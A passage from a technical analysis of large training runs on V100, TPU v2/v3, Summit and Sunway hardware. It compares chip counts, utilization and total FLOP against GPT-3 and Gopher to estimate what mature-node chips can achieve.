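In the same tests, a 1.2-billion-parameter model on a single V100, with no communication between GPUs, ran at 39 TFLOP/s, or 30% of peak. Splitting the 8.3-billion-parameter model across eight GPUs by tensor parallelism reduced the speed per GPU to 77% of that. Running 64 copies of the split model, on 512 GPUs, reduced it only slightly further, to 74% or 76% (the paper gives both). So more than two-thirds of the peak was lost on one chip, and most of the remaining loss came from splitting the model rather than from connecting 32 servers. Each server had 100 GB/s of network bandwidth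 for its 16 GPUs, or 6.25 GB/s per GPU, the same as GPT-3's cluster would have had if eight GPUs shared each connection.

The same paper describes a less famous model that took more compute despite having fewer parameters, which shows that parameter counts alone are a bad way to rank training runs. It has 3.9 billion parameters and follows the design of Google's BERT, which learns to fill in missing words. When the paper appeared, the model was still training and had gone through 1.5 million updates on 1,024 sequences each. If the sequences were 512 tokens long, as is usual for BERT, it had already used 1.8 × 10²² FLOP, more than twice as much as the 8.3-billion-parameter model.

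Shoeybi and colleagues note that Facebook's RoBERTa, a BERT-style model from 2019, trained on twice as many tokens as their own 336-million-parameter model. With the same assumption about sequence length, that makes about 2.1 trillion tokens, seven times as many as GPT-3. RoBERTa was about as large as the 336-million-parameter model, so its training took roughly 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, half as much as the 8.3-billion-parameter model, which has more than twenty times as many parameters.

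### Turing-NLG and the memory problem

NVIDIA reports that Microsoft trained the 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG on 256 V100s, in 16 servers of 16. NVIDIA had used twice as many for Megatron-LM, a model half the size. Microsoft's *Turing-NLG* gives the same training schedule as Megatron-LM's, 300,000 updates on 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, so the run took 1.6 × 10²² FLOP. According to *ZeRO* (2019), which describes the software that Microsoft used, each GPU sustained 41.4 TFLOP/s. The run would have taken about 18 days at that speed, or 23 if that speed includes recomputation.

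Turing-NLG had the highest speed per chip of any of the V100 runs, and Microsoft reached it by solving a memory problem. Training in 16-bit precision usually takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter: two for the parameter, two for its gradient, and twelve for a more precise 32-bit copy of the parameter and the optimizer's two running averages. Turing-NLG's 17 billion parameters therefore need 272 GB, before counting activations. Microsoft says that even a 32 GB GPU cannot hold a model with more than 1.3 billion parameters.

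With tensor parallelism alone, Microsoft would have had to split each copy of the model across 16 GPUs. ZeRO reduced this to four by removing duplicate data. In ordinary data parallelism, every copy of the model stores the same twelve bytes of optimizer data per parameter. In ZeRO's simplest version, described in *Accelerating Large Language Model Training with Hybrid GPU-based Compression* (Xu, Gulhane and colleagues, 2024), each GPU stores only a share of this data, updates only the matching parameters, and sends the results to the other GPUs.

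Turing-NLG trained on 256 GPUs, with each copy of the model split across four, so there were 64 copies. Each GPU held a quarter of the parameters and gradients, which took 17 GB. A quarter of the optimizer's data would have taken another 51 GB, but dividing it among the 64 copies reduced this to 0.8 GB. The total was about 18 GB, which left 14 GB for activations.

Splitting the model into fewer pieces also gave each GPU larger matrices and reduced communication within each layer. Microsoft reports that training took a third as long and needed 256 GPUs, instead of the 1,024 needed with Megatron-LM's software alone.

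Another approach uses the server's ordinary memory to hold data that doesn't fit on the GPU. *Democratizing AI* (Singh, Singhania and colleagues, 2025) cites a test of this method, called KARMA, with a 17-billion-parameter model on 2,048 V100s. It reportedly trained 1.35 times as fast as ZeRO. The method could help a builder who has few HBM stacks, since ordinary memory is much easier to buy. But the V100s in the test had their normal HBM, so the result doesn't show how well a chip would train without it.

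Software thus made the V100's small memory a much less serious limit than it first appears, at the cost of extra communication and arithmetic.

### How the runs compare

The table lists the runs for which enough figures exist. A dagger (†) marks a calculated figure. The other figures come from the developers, with some units converted. Speeds count useful work unless a range or note indicates otherwise.

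| Run | Year | GPUs | Duration | Training FLOP | Speed per GPU, TFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Facebook | 2017 | 256 P100 | 1 hour | 2.8 × 10¹⁸ † | 3 † |
| ResNet-50, larger batch | 2017 | 1,024 P100 | 15 minutes | 2.8 × 10¹⁸ † | 3 † |
| OpenAI Five, model updates only | 2018–19 | 480 to 1,536, probably P100 | 180 days | 6.7 × 10²² | 3 to 9 † |
| Rerun, model updates only | 2019 | 512, probably P100 | 55 days | 1.3 × 10²² | 5.3 † |
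| Megatron-LM, 8.3 billion parameters | 2019 | 512 V100 | 9.2 days † | 7.8 × 10²¹ † | 19 † (29.5 published, probably with recomputation) |
| Turing-NLG | 2020 | 256 V100 | 18 to 23 days † | 1.6 × 10²² † | 41.4, or 31 † if that includes recomputation |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | V100, number not published | Not published | 3.14 × 10²³ | 24.6, or 18 † if that includes recomputation |

Useful speeds on the V100 range from 18 to 41 TFLOP/s. GPT-3 is in the lower half, so OpenAI's figure is conservative, but not extremely so. Turing-NLG ran faster, but it used far fewer chips than GPT-3 probably did and had to be split only four ways.

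Clusters did not grow steadily. Researchers were already using 1,024 P100s for one job in 2017, and OpenAI Five used almost 3,000 GPUs at its largest, if both of its groups of GPUs peaked at the same time. NVIDIA and Microsoft then trained the largest language models of their time on 512 and 256 GPUs, respectively. Total chip-time grew much more than cluster size. The one-hour ResNet-50 run took about 11 GPU-days, and GPT-3 took 148,000. Between those two runs, the added chip-time increased compute by a factor of about 14,000, while faster chips and better use of them increased it by a factor of only eight.

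GPT-3 took 20 times as much compute as Turing-NLG and 40 times as much as the 8.3-billion-parameter Megatron-LM model, though all three were trained on V100s. On 12 May 2020, *ZeRO* still described Turing-NLG as the largest model in the world, and OpenAI introduced GPT-3 later that month. An analyst who used the largest known V100 language model to estimate the limit of V100 training would have been too low by a factor of 20. The largest published run is only a lower bound on what a chip can do, and its size mostly reflects how much someone was willing to spend.

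The jump was smaller for OpenAI itself. GPT-3 took 4.7 times as much compute as OpenAI Five, but if OpenAI Five ran at Rerun's speed, its model updates needed about 145,000 GPU-days, almost exactly as many as GPT-3. Including the GPUs used to choose moves, the total was perhaps twice as high. OpenAI had therefore already used this much GPU time on one project a year earlier, and the increase in compute came from the faster chip.

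### V100s with newer software

Researchers were still testing language-model training on V100s in 2024, when Xu and colleagues used up to 192 of them on the Lassen supercomputer to test training of the 20-billion-parameter model GPT-NeoX-20B. They compressed the data that GPUs send each other. Compressing all of it heavily raised the speed per GPU by 22.5%, but the model learned less well. Compressing the gradients heavily and the other data more lightly raised speed by 13% to 17%, depending on the measure, and the model learned as well as it had without compression.

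The team tested training speed and did not train a complete model. The tests show that communication still slowed V100s on a 2024 software stack, and that software could recover some of the lost speed. The first result is also a reason for caution about speed records on old chips, because a method that raises FLOP/s can make each operation less useful.

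## Runs on Google's TPU v2 and v3

Google trained many of its large models on its 16nm chips, the TPU v2 and TPU v3. The TPU v3's peak throughput is 123 TFLOP/s, close to the V100's 125 TFLOP/s, so its runs provide more evidence of what a chip of that class can do. The records of Google's runs are also better than those for GPT-3, because Google's staff could read chip counts, dates and speeds from their own systems.

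Patterson and colleagues published measurements for the first five runs in the table. The Gopher figures come from *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021), and the LaMDA figures come from *LaMDA* (2022). A dagger (†) marks a calculated figure.

| Run | When it ran | Chips | Days | FLOP performed | TFLOP/s per chip | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved Transformer search | Dec 2018 | 200 TPU v2 | 6.8 | 2.91 × 10²¹ | 24.8 | 54% † |
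| T5 | Sept 2019 | 512 TPU v3 | 20 | 4.05 × 10²² | 45.6 | 37% † |
| Meena | Dec 2019 | 1,024 TPU v3 | 30 | 1.12 × 10²³ | 42.3 | 34% † |
| GShard-600B | Apr 2020 | 1,024 TPU v3 | 3.1 | 1.33 × 10²² | 48.0 | 39% † |
| Switch Transformer | Oct 2020 | 1,024 TPU v3 | 27 | 8.22 × 10²² | 34.4 | 28% † |
| Gopher | Nov–Dec 2020 | 4,096 TPU v3 | 38 | 6.31 × 10²³ | 46.5 † | 38% † |
| LaMDA | Not published | 1,024 TPU v3 | 57.7 | 3.55 × 10²³ | 69.5 † | 56.5% |

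The run in the first row was an automated search for a better model design. T5 is a general language model with 11 billion parameters, Meena is a chatbot with 2.6 billion, and GShard-600B is a translation model that covers 100 languages.

### Utilization compared with GPT-3

Every TPU v3 run in the table had a higher utilization than GPT-3, which used just under 20% of the V100's peak. Switch Transformer, the slowest of the TPU v3 runs, was 1.4 times as fast per chip as GPT-3, and GShard-600B was almost twice as fast as GPT-3. Switch Transformer and GShard-600B are both mixture-of-experts models with about 1.5 billion active parameters, so an analyst can't infer much about a model's utilization from the fact that it is this type.

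Part of the gap may come from different ways of counting. Google's profiling tool counted all the operations the chips performed, including any recomputation. Brown and colleagues instead calculated T5's training compute from the model, and got 3.3 × 10²² FLOP. Dividing that by the chip-time gives 37 TFLOP/s of useful work per chip, or 30% of peak. That is 1.5 to 2 times GPT-3's useful speed of 18 to 24.6 TFLOP/s.

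T5 is also an exception to the rule of six operations per parameter per token. One half of the model processes the input and the other half generates the output, and each token passes through only one of them. Brown and colleagues therefore count three operations. Using six would give 6.6 × 10²² FLOP, considerably more than the chips performed.

Patterson and colleagues found a similar reversal in energy use. According to the chips' specifications, the V100 does 1.5 times as much arithmetic per watt as the TPU v3, but in their measurements of large language models, the TPU v3 did twice as much per watt.

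### BERT, AlphaFold 2 and AlphaZero

Some of the best-known models from these years took very little compute. Brown and colleagues estimate that training the larger version of BERT, Google's 2018 language model, took 5.33 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about one six-hundredth of GPT-3's training compute. At T5's useful speed, 64 TPU v3s could repeat that training in less than three days.

AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, trained on a cluster of that size. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* gives the hardware as 128 TPU v3 cores, which is 64 chips, and the training time as about one week plus four days of fine-tuning. At peak speed, the chips could have performed 7.5 × 10²¹ FLOP in that time, or 2.4% of GPT-3's total. The true figure is probably below 1%. A limit on training compute low enough to rule out GPT-3 could therefore still allow many training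 runs the size of AlphaFold 2's.

AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. During training, DeepMind used 5,000 TPU v1s to generate the games and a much smaller number of TPU v2s to update the model. Only the TPU v2s count towards training compute, because the TPU v1 is a 28nm chip that cannot train models.

The two versions of the AlphaZero paper give different numbers of TPU v2s. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) gives 64. The 2018 journal version, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, gives 16. In both, the chess program reached its 300,000th update after four hours, which suggests that the hardware was the same. A TPU board carries four chips, so the most likely explanation is that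 16 is the number of boards.

AlphaZero's longest training run, for Go, took 13 days. In that time, its 64 TPU v2s could perform at most 3.3 × 10²¹ FLOP. Its 5,000 TPU v1s could perform up to 5.2 × 10²³ 8-bit integer operations, more than 150 times as many. Including those operations would rank AlphaZero above GPT-3 in training compute.

But anyone planning a similar project also has to account for the chips that played the games. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) describes a TPU v1 as roughly equal to NVIDIA's Titan V card at running a trained model, and the Titan V has the same chip design as the V100. A builder without a stock of cheap inference chips might have to assign thousands of V100-class chips to playing games.

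### The size of the LaMDA run

LaMDA is a Google dialogue model with 137 billion parameters. Training it took somewhat more compute than training GPT-3, but 59,000 chip-days instead of 148,000. Its utilization of 56.5% is the highest published for any large run on V100-class chips. If that figure includes recomputation of the whole forward pass, useful utilization was about 42%, still more than twice GPT-3's.

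Published figures for LaMDA's total training compute differ. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 5.54 × 10²³ FLOP, based on six operations per parameter for each of 674 billion tokens. The LaMDA paper gives 3.55 × 10²³, calculated from the hardware. The higher figure would make LaMDA a candidate for the largest run on this class of chip.

The lower figure is almost certainly right. To perform 5.54 × 10²³ FLOP in 57.7 days, each of the 1,024 chips would have had to sustain 108 TFLOP/s, or 88% of peak, and no other large run in the record comes close to that. The 674 billion tokens are probably an error or a count of something else. Dividing a claimed compute total by chip-time takes a minute and will catch many mistakes of this kind.

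### Gopher, the largest completed run

DeepMind's Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, appears to be the largest model that anyone has fully trained on V100-class chips alone. Rae and colleagues trained it for 920 hours on 4,096 TPU v3s. They give the number of chips and the number of hours in different places, but their carbon estimate provides a way to check that all the chips ran the whole time. At 283 watts per chip, plus 8% for the data centre's overhead, 4,096 chips use 1,152 megawatt-hours in 920 hours. At the local 0.33 tonnes of CO₂ per megawatt-hour, that makes 380 tonnes, which matches the figure they report.

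Gopher took 157,000 chip-days, only 6% more than GPT-3. The published total of 6.31 × 10²³ FLOP is twice GPT-3's, but it includes recomputation. The six-operation rule, with 300 billion tokens, gives 5.04 × 10²³ FLOP, which is 1.6 times GPT-3's total on the same basis. Later papers give slightly higher figures. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* gives 5.46 × 10²³ because it assumes 325 billion tokens, and *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) gives 5.76 × 10²³. The safest figure for comparisons with other runs is 5 × 10²³.

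DeepMind trained Gopher at a useful speed of 37 TFLOP/s per chip, or 30% of peak. T5 trained at the same useful speed per chip, but with an eighth as many chips and a model one twenty-fifth the size. Gopher's larger scale therefore did not reduce speed per chip, which is strong evidence that a large cluster of 16nm chips can reach 30% of peak.

A full TPU v3 system, which Google calls a pod, has 1,024 chips. Meena, GShard-600B, Switch Transformer and LaMDA each used that many chips, and DeepMind trained Gopher on four pods. The direct links between chips in a pod were fast enough for DeepMind to use only tensor and data parallelism there, with an overhead of about 10%, and it used pipeline parallelism between pods.

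Rae and colleagues also measured how the chips spent their time:

| Activity | Share of chip time |
|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication in the model's layers | 51% |
| Recomputation | 17% |
| Idle time in the pipeline | 9% |
| Attention | 8% |
| Communication for tensor parallelism | 7% |
| Parameter updates, including combining gradients | 3% |
| Other | 5% |

Attention took 8% of the time, although it accounts for only one or two percent of the arithmetic in a model of this shape. Most of that time went to encoding the distances between tokens, a step limited by data movement rather than arithmetic. These timings are from the second part of the run, after DeepMind had doubled the batch from 3 million tokens to 6 million. With the smaller batch, pipeline idling and parameter updates took about twice as large a share of the time.

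Recomputation was the largest avoidable overhead, and Rae and colleagues call it "an immense tax". It was needed because memory was limited. Gopher's parameters and optimizer data filled 2.5 tebibytes, the entire memory of 80 TPU v3s, before any gradients or activations. If the chips could have stored every activation, the run would have taken 17% less time, and useful utilization would have been about 36%. A builder who could get more memory per chip would therefore train faster without changing the processor.

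DeepMind had already saved 1,120 GB of memory by keeping the parameters only in BF16, without the usual 32-bit copy. Because BF16 has few fraction bits, ordinary rounding would erase many small updates. DeepMind instead used stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random, with the nearer value more likely, and so preserves small updates on average. The team later found that this did not fully match the quality of training with a 32-bit copy.

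DeepMind published Gopher in December 2021, a year after the run ended. Developers don't have to announce their largest runs promptly, and a secretive developer would have good reason to delay or withhold the announcement.

### Possible rivals

The closest rival is DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. DeepMind designed it to use the same compute as Gopher, and the six-operation rule gives 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly more than Gopher. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* lists both TPU v3 and TPU v4 as hardware for its models, with no breakdown by model. The TPU v4 is a 7nm chip, so Chinchilla can't be counted as a mature-node run.

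*Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (2022) lists the hardware of many language models that followed GPT-3. The ones that clearly exceeded Gopher's compute used newer chips. Google's PaLM, for instance, took 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP on 6,144 TPU v4s. AI21's Jurassic-1, which has 178 billion parameters, trained on 800 GPUs of an unnamed type. Training it on roughly 300 billion tokens, which was typical at the time, would have taken 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP, about the same as GPT-3.

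Microsoft's DeBERTa looks like a stronger candidate only by chip count. The same list shows it using 4,096 V100s, as many chips as Gopher had. Its largest version has only 1.5 billion parameters and would have needed 56 trillion training tokens to match Gopher's compute, so either the training run was short or the chip count is wrong.

### Why the TPU v2 outran the P100

The P100 and the TPU v2 are both 16nm chips with similar memory bandwidth, so comparing them shows how much performance can depend on things other than the node. Patterson and colleagues tested both chips on the translation model Transformer (Big). Each TPU v2 sustained 28.8 TFLOP/s, 4.3 times the P100's 6.7, and did 5.6 times as much work per watt. On a second model, Evolved Transformer, the TPU v2 was about five times as fast as the P100.

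The TPU v2's peak is 2.2 times the P100's 16-bit peak, and measured against those peaks, its utilization was about twice the P100's, so the two factors contribute almost equally to the 4.3-fold gap. But Patterson and colleagues do not specify which number format the P100 used. Jouppi recalled that when Google planned the TPU v2, training ran on CPUs and GPUs in 32-bit arithmetic. If the P100 test also used 32-bit arithmetic, the chip reached 63% of its 32-bit peak, the same utilization as the TPU v2. In that case, the whole gap comes from the TPU v2's much higher peak in a format that was easy to train in.

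In *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022), Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues attribute the TPUs' energy savings over the P100 to more specialised logic, newer fabrication technology and better utilization. Newer fabrication can explain only the results for the TPU v4, which they also tested. The P100 and TPU v2 belong to the same fabrication generation, so the difference between them must come from design and software.

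The most important design choice was the matrix unit, which the P100 lacks. The TPU v2 has two grids of 128×128 multipliers, known as systolic arrays. Each multiplier passes numbers directly to its neighbours, so a number that enters at the edge of the grid is used in 128 multiplications before it leaves. Large grids have an advantage because the arithmetic grows with the grid's area, while the data needed to feed it grows only with its perimeter. If a grid is too large, though, small matrices leave much of it idle. In Google's simulations of image models, a single 256×256 grid was busy 22% to 30% of the time, while four 128×128 grids, with the same total number of multipliers, were busy 37% to 48% of the time.

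The second choice was BF16, which allows smaller multipliers and needs no loss scaling. According to Jouppi, the format began as a way to save storage. Google's software was already cutting 32-bit numbers down to their first 16 bits, and the hardware team realised that it could feed those numbers straight into the multipliers. Avoiding loss scaling made a large practical difference because, when Google compared the chips, many of its production models still ran in 32-bit arithmetic on V100s and so gained nothing from the V100's Tensor Cores.

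The speed of these runs also depended on software. The TPU v2 has no caches, which most processors use to keep recently used data close at hand, so Google's compiler, XLA, has to plan every movement of data in advance. XLA also merges successive steps so that intermediate results don't have to be written to memory and read back. This merging alone made models on the TPU v2 run 1.8 to 6.3 times as fast. Such software takes time to mature. Between two rounds of the MLPerf speed tests, six months apart, the median result improved 2.1-fold on TPUs and 1.3-fold on the longer-established GPUs. A new chip will probably start well below the speeds in Google's published record.

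Jouppi calls the links between chips the second key feature of the TPU, after the systolic arrays. The links take up 13% of the TPU v2's area. They probably made little difference in a test with eight chips and a small model, but they matter much more in large runs. A TPU v3's links carry 280 GB/s in each direction and connect the whole pod, whereas each V100 in GPT-3's cluster probably had about 6 GB/s for traffic outside its server.

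With well-tuned software, the V100 was about as fast as the TPU v3. In the 2019 MLPerf tests, where NVIDIA's engineers tuned the software, the V100 ran 1.9 times as fast as a TPU v2, and the TPU v3 ran 1.8 times as fast as a TPU v2. On Google's production models, the V100 reached only 0.4 times the speed of a TPU v2, mainly because those models ran on it in 32-bit arithmetic. GPT-3 trained in 16-bit arithmetic, so 32-bit arithmetic does not explain its low utilization. The slower network and the software probably explain more of GPT-3's low utilization than the processor does. A builder with TPU-style links on a V100-class chip and a capable software team could reasonably plan for 30% of peak instead of 20%.

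## Training across a whole supercomputer: Summit and Sunway

Gopher's training run, on 4,096 TPU v3s, is the largest completed run on V100-class chips, but some supercomputers have far more chips of that generation. Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, had 27,648 V100s. China's latest Sunway supercomputer has over 100,000 chips, which SMIC reportedly makes on a 14nm process. Researchers have run single, short training jobs on almost all of each machine. These jobs reached 1 to 1.5 EFLOP/s, roughly seven to ten times Gopher's useful speed.

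### Summit

*Highly-scalable, physics-informed GANs for learning solutions of stochastic PDEs* (2019) describes Summit's hardware. Summit had 4,608 servers, each with six 16 GB V100s, for a total peak of 3.46 EFLOP/s. Each server could send 23 GB/s over the network, or just under 4 GB/s per GPU. Each GPU in GPT-3's cluster probably had about 6 GB/s, so network bandwidth doesn't explain Summit's higher speeds.

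Kurth and colleagues (2018) used 27,360 of the V100s to train a model that marks extreme weather in the output of climate simulations. *Exascale Deep Learning for Scientific Inverse Problems* (Laanait, Romero and colleagues, 2019) reports a training speed of 38.45 TFLOP/s per GPU, or 31% of peak. *Deploying Scientific AI Networks at Petaflop Scale* (Brayford and Vallecorsa, 2020) gives the sustained speed of the whole job as 999 PFLOP/s. The work shared the 2018 Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing. A second model in the same project reached 492 PFLOP/s, so the speed depended heavily on the model.

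Kurth and colleagues reduced communication somewhat by having the GPUs combine their gradients only at every other step. This made training faster, but each update relied partly on outdated information.

Laanait and colleagues combined gradients at every step and still went faster. They used 27,600 V100s to train a model that reconstructs the arrangement of atoms in a material from electron microscope measurements. They report a "peak" speed of 2.15 EFLOP/s and a sustained speed of 1.54 EFLOP/s. The peak speed counts only the time the GPUs spent on the model's main calculations, while the sustained speed also counts communication and data loading. An estimate of training compute should use the sustained speed, which works out to 56 TFLOP/s per GPU, or 45% of the V100's specified peak.

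The paper gives enough detail to check this figure. On a single node, each GPU performed 5.15 × 10¹³ operations per step in 0.863 seconds, or 59.7 TFLOP/s. On 4,600 nodes, each GPU ran at 93% of that speed, which comes to 1.53 EFLOP/s across 27,600 GPUs.

### What made the scaling work

The model had only 220 million parameters, so each V100 could hold a complete copy and the team needed only data parallelism. Each GPU processed one training example per step, and the GPUs then combined their gradients, which take up 440 MB in a 16-bit format. Each node has to send about twice that amount, which takes 38 milliseconds at 23 GB/s, or 4% of a step. Much of this transfer can happen while the GPUs are still calculating other gradients, so in principle Summit's network had plenty of bandwidth.

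Coordinating the GPUs was the harder problem. The team used Horovod, an open-source library for combining gradients. GPUs may finish their gradients in different orders, but they must combine them in the same order or the job locks up. In Horovod's original version, one process collected messages from all the others, identified which gradients were ready on every GPU, and sent back a list. With thousands of GPUs, this exchange held up training.

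Laanait and colleagues replaced it with a much shorter exchange. Every step involves the same gradients, so each process can store the list and mark the finished ones in a string of ones and zeros. A single network operation then finds the gradients that every process has finished. The team also sorted the gradients into groups and sent each group only when it was complete, so the software could check for finished gradients often without sending many tiny messages. According to the paper, the two changes together made scaling more than eight times as efficient. Power consumption stayed almost constant during training, which is separate evidence that the GPUs spent little time waiting for one another.

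Summit's GPUs together read about 14 TB/s of training data, over 0.5 GB/s each, but the shared file system could deliver only 2.5 TB/s. The team therefore generated the data by simulation on each node and stored it on the node's own flash drive. Language models need much less data. GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens would fit in about 600 GB, at two bytes per token.

Most of these solutions would help with any large training job, but they don't address the extra communication needed when a model is too big for one GPU. Summit's 1.54 EFLOP/s is therefore good evidence that 27,600 V100s can work on one job, but weaker evidence of how fast they could train a large language model.

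### Language models on Summit

*RedPajama* (2024) describes two finished language models trained on Summit, one with 3 billion parameters trained on 800 billion tokens and one with 7 billion trained on just over a trillion. At six operations per parameter per token, the larger model took 4.2 × 10²² FLOP, about an eighth of GPT-3's total. All of Summit could have trained it in 17 hours at the speed per V100 reached in GPT-3's training.

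The developers had to work around three problems with Summit. Much standard AI software had no version for its IBM processors. The V100 lacks BF16, so they trained in FP16 with loss scaling and made smaller updates than similar models used, which may have affected how well the models learned. Six GPUs per node also made it awkward to split a model, since engineers usually divide models into two, four or eight parts. None of these problems prevented training, and a new builder could avoid all three by designing the machine for AI from the start.

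### Sunway

The Sunway machine, also called OceanLight, is at the National Supercomputing Center in Wuxi. The Next Platform's *How China Made An Exascale Supercomputer Out Of Old 14 Nanometer Tech* attributes the machine's SW26010-Pro chips to SMIC's 14nm process. Each chip has six groups of 64 computing cores, and each group has its own management core and 16 GB of memory. The chip's peak 16-bit throughput is 55.3 TFLOP/s, less than half the V100's.

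All the chips covered so far that trained large models had high-bandwidth memory. The SW26010-Pro uses ordinary DDR4, which gives it 96 GB per chip but only 307 GB/s of bandwidth, about a third of the V100's. Its peak arithmetic speed is also lower, so in 16-bit AI training it must perform 180 operations on each byte it fetches to stay fully busy, about 30% more than the V100, which needs almost 140. *Towards Exascale Computation for Turbomachinery Flows* (2023) lists Sunway's low bandwidth relative to its arithmetic speed as a problem, but that paper is about scientific simulation, which usually needs 64-bit arithmetic. In 64-bit work, Sunway needs about five times as many operations per byte as the V100. Sunway doesn't show that a faster chip could manage with DDR4, because a chip with the V100's peak speed and Sunway's memory would need over 400 operations per byte in 16-bit training.

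In 2022, the BaGuaLu team, from Tsinghua University, Alibaba and other Chinese institutions, reported training a mixture-of-experts model with 14.5 trillion parameters on 96,000 of these chips. The job ran at 1.002 EFLOP/s, so

1.002 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s ÷ 96,000 = 10.4 TFLOP/s per chip

which is 19% of the 16-bit peak. That is almost the same utilization as GPT-3's, on a chip without HBM. In absolute terms each chip was less than half as fast as a V100 training GPT-3, and about 41,000 V100s at GPT-3's speed would match the whole job.

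BaGuaLu used mixed precision, with much of the work in 16 bits, where the machine's peak is about four times as high as in 32 or 64 bits. The Next Platform gives the peak as 1.51 EFLOP/s, which is correct for 64-bit and 32-bit arithmetic on 107,520 chips. Dividing BaGuaLu's speed by that number gives 66%, which overstates its utilization.

Mixture-of-experts models suit this machine because they need a lot of memory for relatively little arithmetic. The 96,000 chips have 9.2 million GB of memory in total. At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, a 14.5-trillion-parameter model takes up 232,000 GB, or 2.5% of that. The team also said it could train a model with 174 trillion parameters, which would take up about 30% at the same rate. The Next Platform could not see how the larger model would fit, apparently because it assumed that the smaller one already filled the memory. These parameter counts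 demonstrate the machine's memory capacity but are a poor guide to how much compute a useful run could deliver.

BaGuaLu required about 60,000 lines of custom code. NVIDIA's software libraries do not work on Sunway, so the team had to write its own routines for the calculations inside each chip. To distribute the model, the team combined data parallelism with placing the model's experts (blocks of parameters that each handle only some of the tokens) on different nodes. A node must then send each token to the nodes that hold its experts and get the results back, which creates traffic across the whole machine. The Next Platform describes Sunway's network as threefold oversubscribed, so its shared links can carry only a third of what the nodes could send at once.

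Developers were still improving the chip's basic software after BaGuaLu. *SwFormer* describes faster versions of matrix multiplication and attention for a mode in which the chip's groups of cores share their memory. This mode can hold larger models, but most earlier optimization was for groups working separately. Similar work on a new chip would probably continue for years after the first successful run.

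### Ninety days on the whole machine

If each machine had sustained its demonstrated speed for 90 days (7.78 million seconds), it would have delivered more than ten times Gopher's training compute of about 5 × 10²³ FLOP.

| Demonstration | Chips | Sustained speed | Share of 16-bit peak | FLOP in 90 days | Multiple of Gopher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit, Kurth and colleagues | 27,360 V100 | 0.999 EFLOP/s | 29% | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | 15 |
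| Summit, Laanait and colleagues | 27,600 V100 | 1.54 EFLOP/s | 45% | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 24 |
| Sunway, BaGuaLu | 96,000 SW26010-Pro | 1.002 EFLOP/s | 19% | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | 15 |

At these speeds, Summit could have matched Gopher's compute in four days and Sunway in six.

Most of the gap comes from chip-time. Ninety days on 27,600 V100s is 2.5 million chip-days, and Gopher used 157,000, so Summit would have done 16 times as much computation even at Gopher's speed per chip. Nobody used that much V100 time on one model because scientists shared Summit and applied for time through peer-reviewed proposals, and companies had newer chips by the time they wanted to do runs of this size. Neither reason would apply to a government that had only mature-node chips and wanted a large model badly enough.

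### Testing the extrapolation

Summit would probably train a language model at less than the 1.54 EFLOP/s it reached on the image model, which fitted on one GPU and consisted mainly of large, regular calculations that the Tensor Cores handle well. V100s training language models sustained 18 to 41 TFLOP/s each. At GPT-3's rate of 24.6 TFLOP/s per GPU, 27,600 V100s would deliver 5.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, about ten times Gopher's compute. At 18 TFLOP/s, they would deliver 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about eight times Gopher's compute.

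Even GPT-3's speed might be hard to maintain on so many GPUs because batch size is limited. If each copy of GPT-3 were split across 96 GPUs in 12 stages, as assumed earlier, Summit would hold about 287 copies, and each would get only five or six of the 1,560 sequences in GPT-3's batch. By the formula for pipeline idling, the GPUs would then spend twice as long idle as working. A batch ten times as large would reduce the idle time to 20% of the working time. Laanait and colleagues used a batch of 27,600 examples, one per GPU. The same number of GPT-3 sequences would contain 57 million tokens, 18 times its actual batch. A builder using a whole supercomputer would therefore need a model and training method that can make good use of very large batches, or accept a lower speed.

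The demonstrations were also very short. Laanait and colleagues trained for up to 2,000 steps, which takes about half an hour. On 4,096 nodes, the most for which they report how well the model learned, this comes to 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 1% of GPT-3's total. Accuracy improved as they added nodes and data, but in the example they show, even the model trained on 1,024 nodes could not reconstruct the whole image faithfully. BaGuaLu was also a test of speed and scale, and it does not seem to have produced a finished model with 14.5 trillion parameters.

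Over three months, hardware failures would matter much more. Neither demonstration provides a failure rate, but failures become more frequent as the number of nodes grows. If each node fails once in five years on average, a machine with 4,600 nodes has a failure about every nine and a half hours, and one with 96,000 nodes has a failure about every 27 minutes. If the operators save the model every ten minutes and need five minutes to restart, each failure takes up about ten minutes: five for the restart and an average of five minutes of lost work. The smaller machine would lose about 2% of its time and the larger one more than a third. Sunway's 90-day total would fall to about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, still ten times Gopher's. Less reliable nodes could make a single job on the whole machine impractical, but operators could use fewer nodes or keep spares ready.

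Five minutes is a realistic restart time for a moderately large cluster. *BaGuaLu-2* (Zhai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports 284 seconds on 512 GPUs, not counting the time people took to respond. The crashes in these tests came from the model, not from broken hardware. In about 3% of steps, the model sent so many tokens to the same experts that some GPUs could run out of memory. Training reached 30% utilization between crashes with settings chosen for speed, and 24.6% with safer settings. A restart took as long as 16 normal steps, so a crash at every such overload would add almost half to the training time and make the faster settings slower overall. Speeds from short demonstrations may therefore come from settings that operators would not choose for a long run.

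Ordinary scientific supercomputers also need a lot of preparation before they can train an AI model for months. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes training Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter language model, on a Swiss supercomputer with much newer NVIDIA chips. The engineers had to remove storage bottlenecks and stabilize the network before the machine could support a long run. They succeeded, so these problems are mainly a reason to allow for delay.

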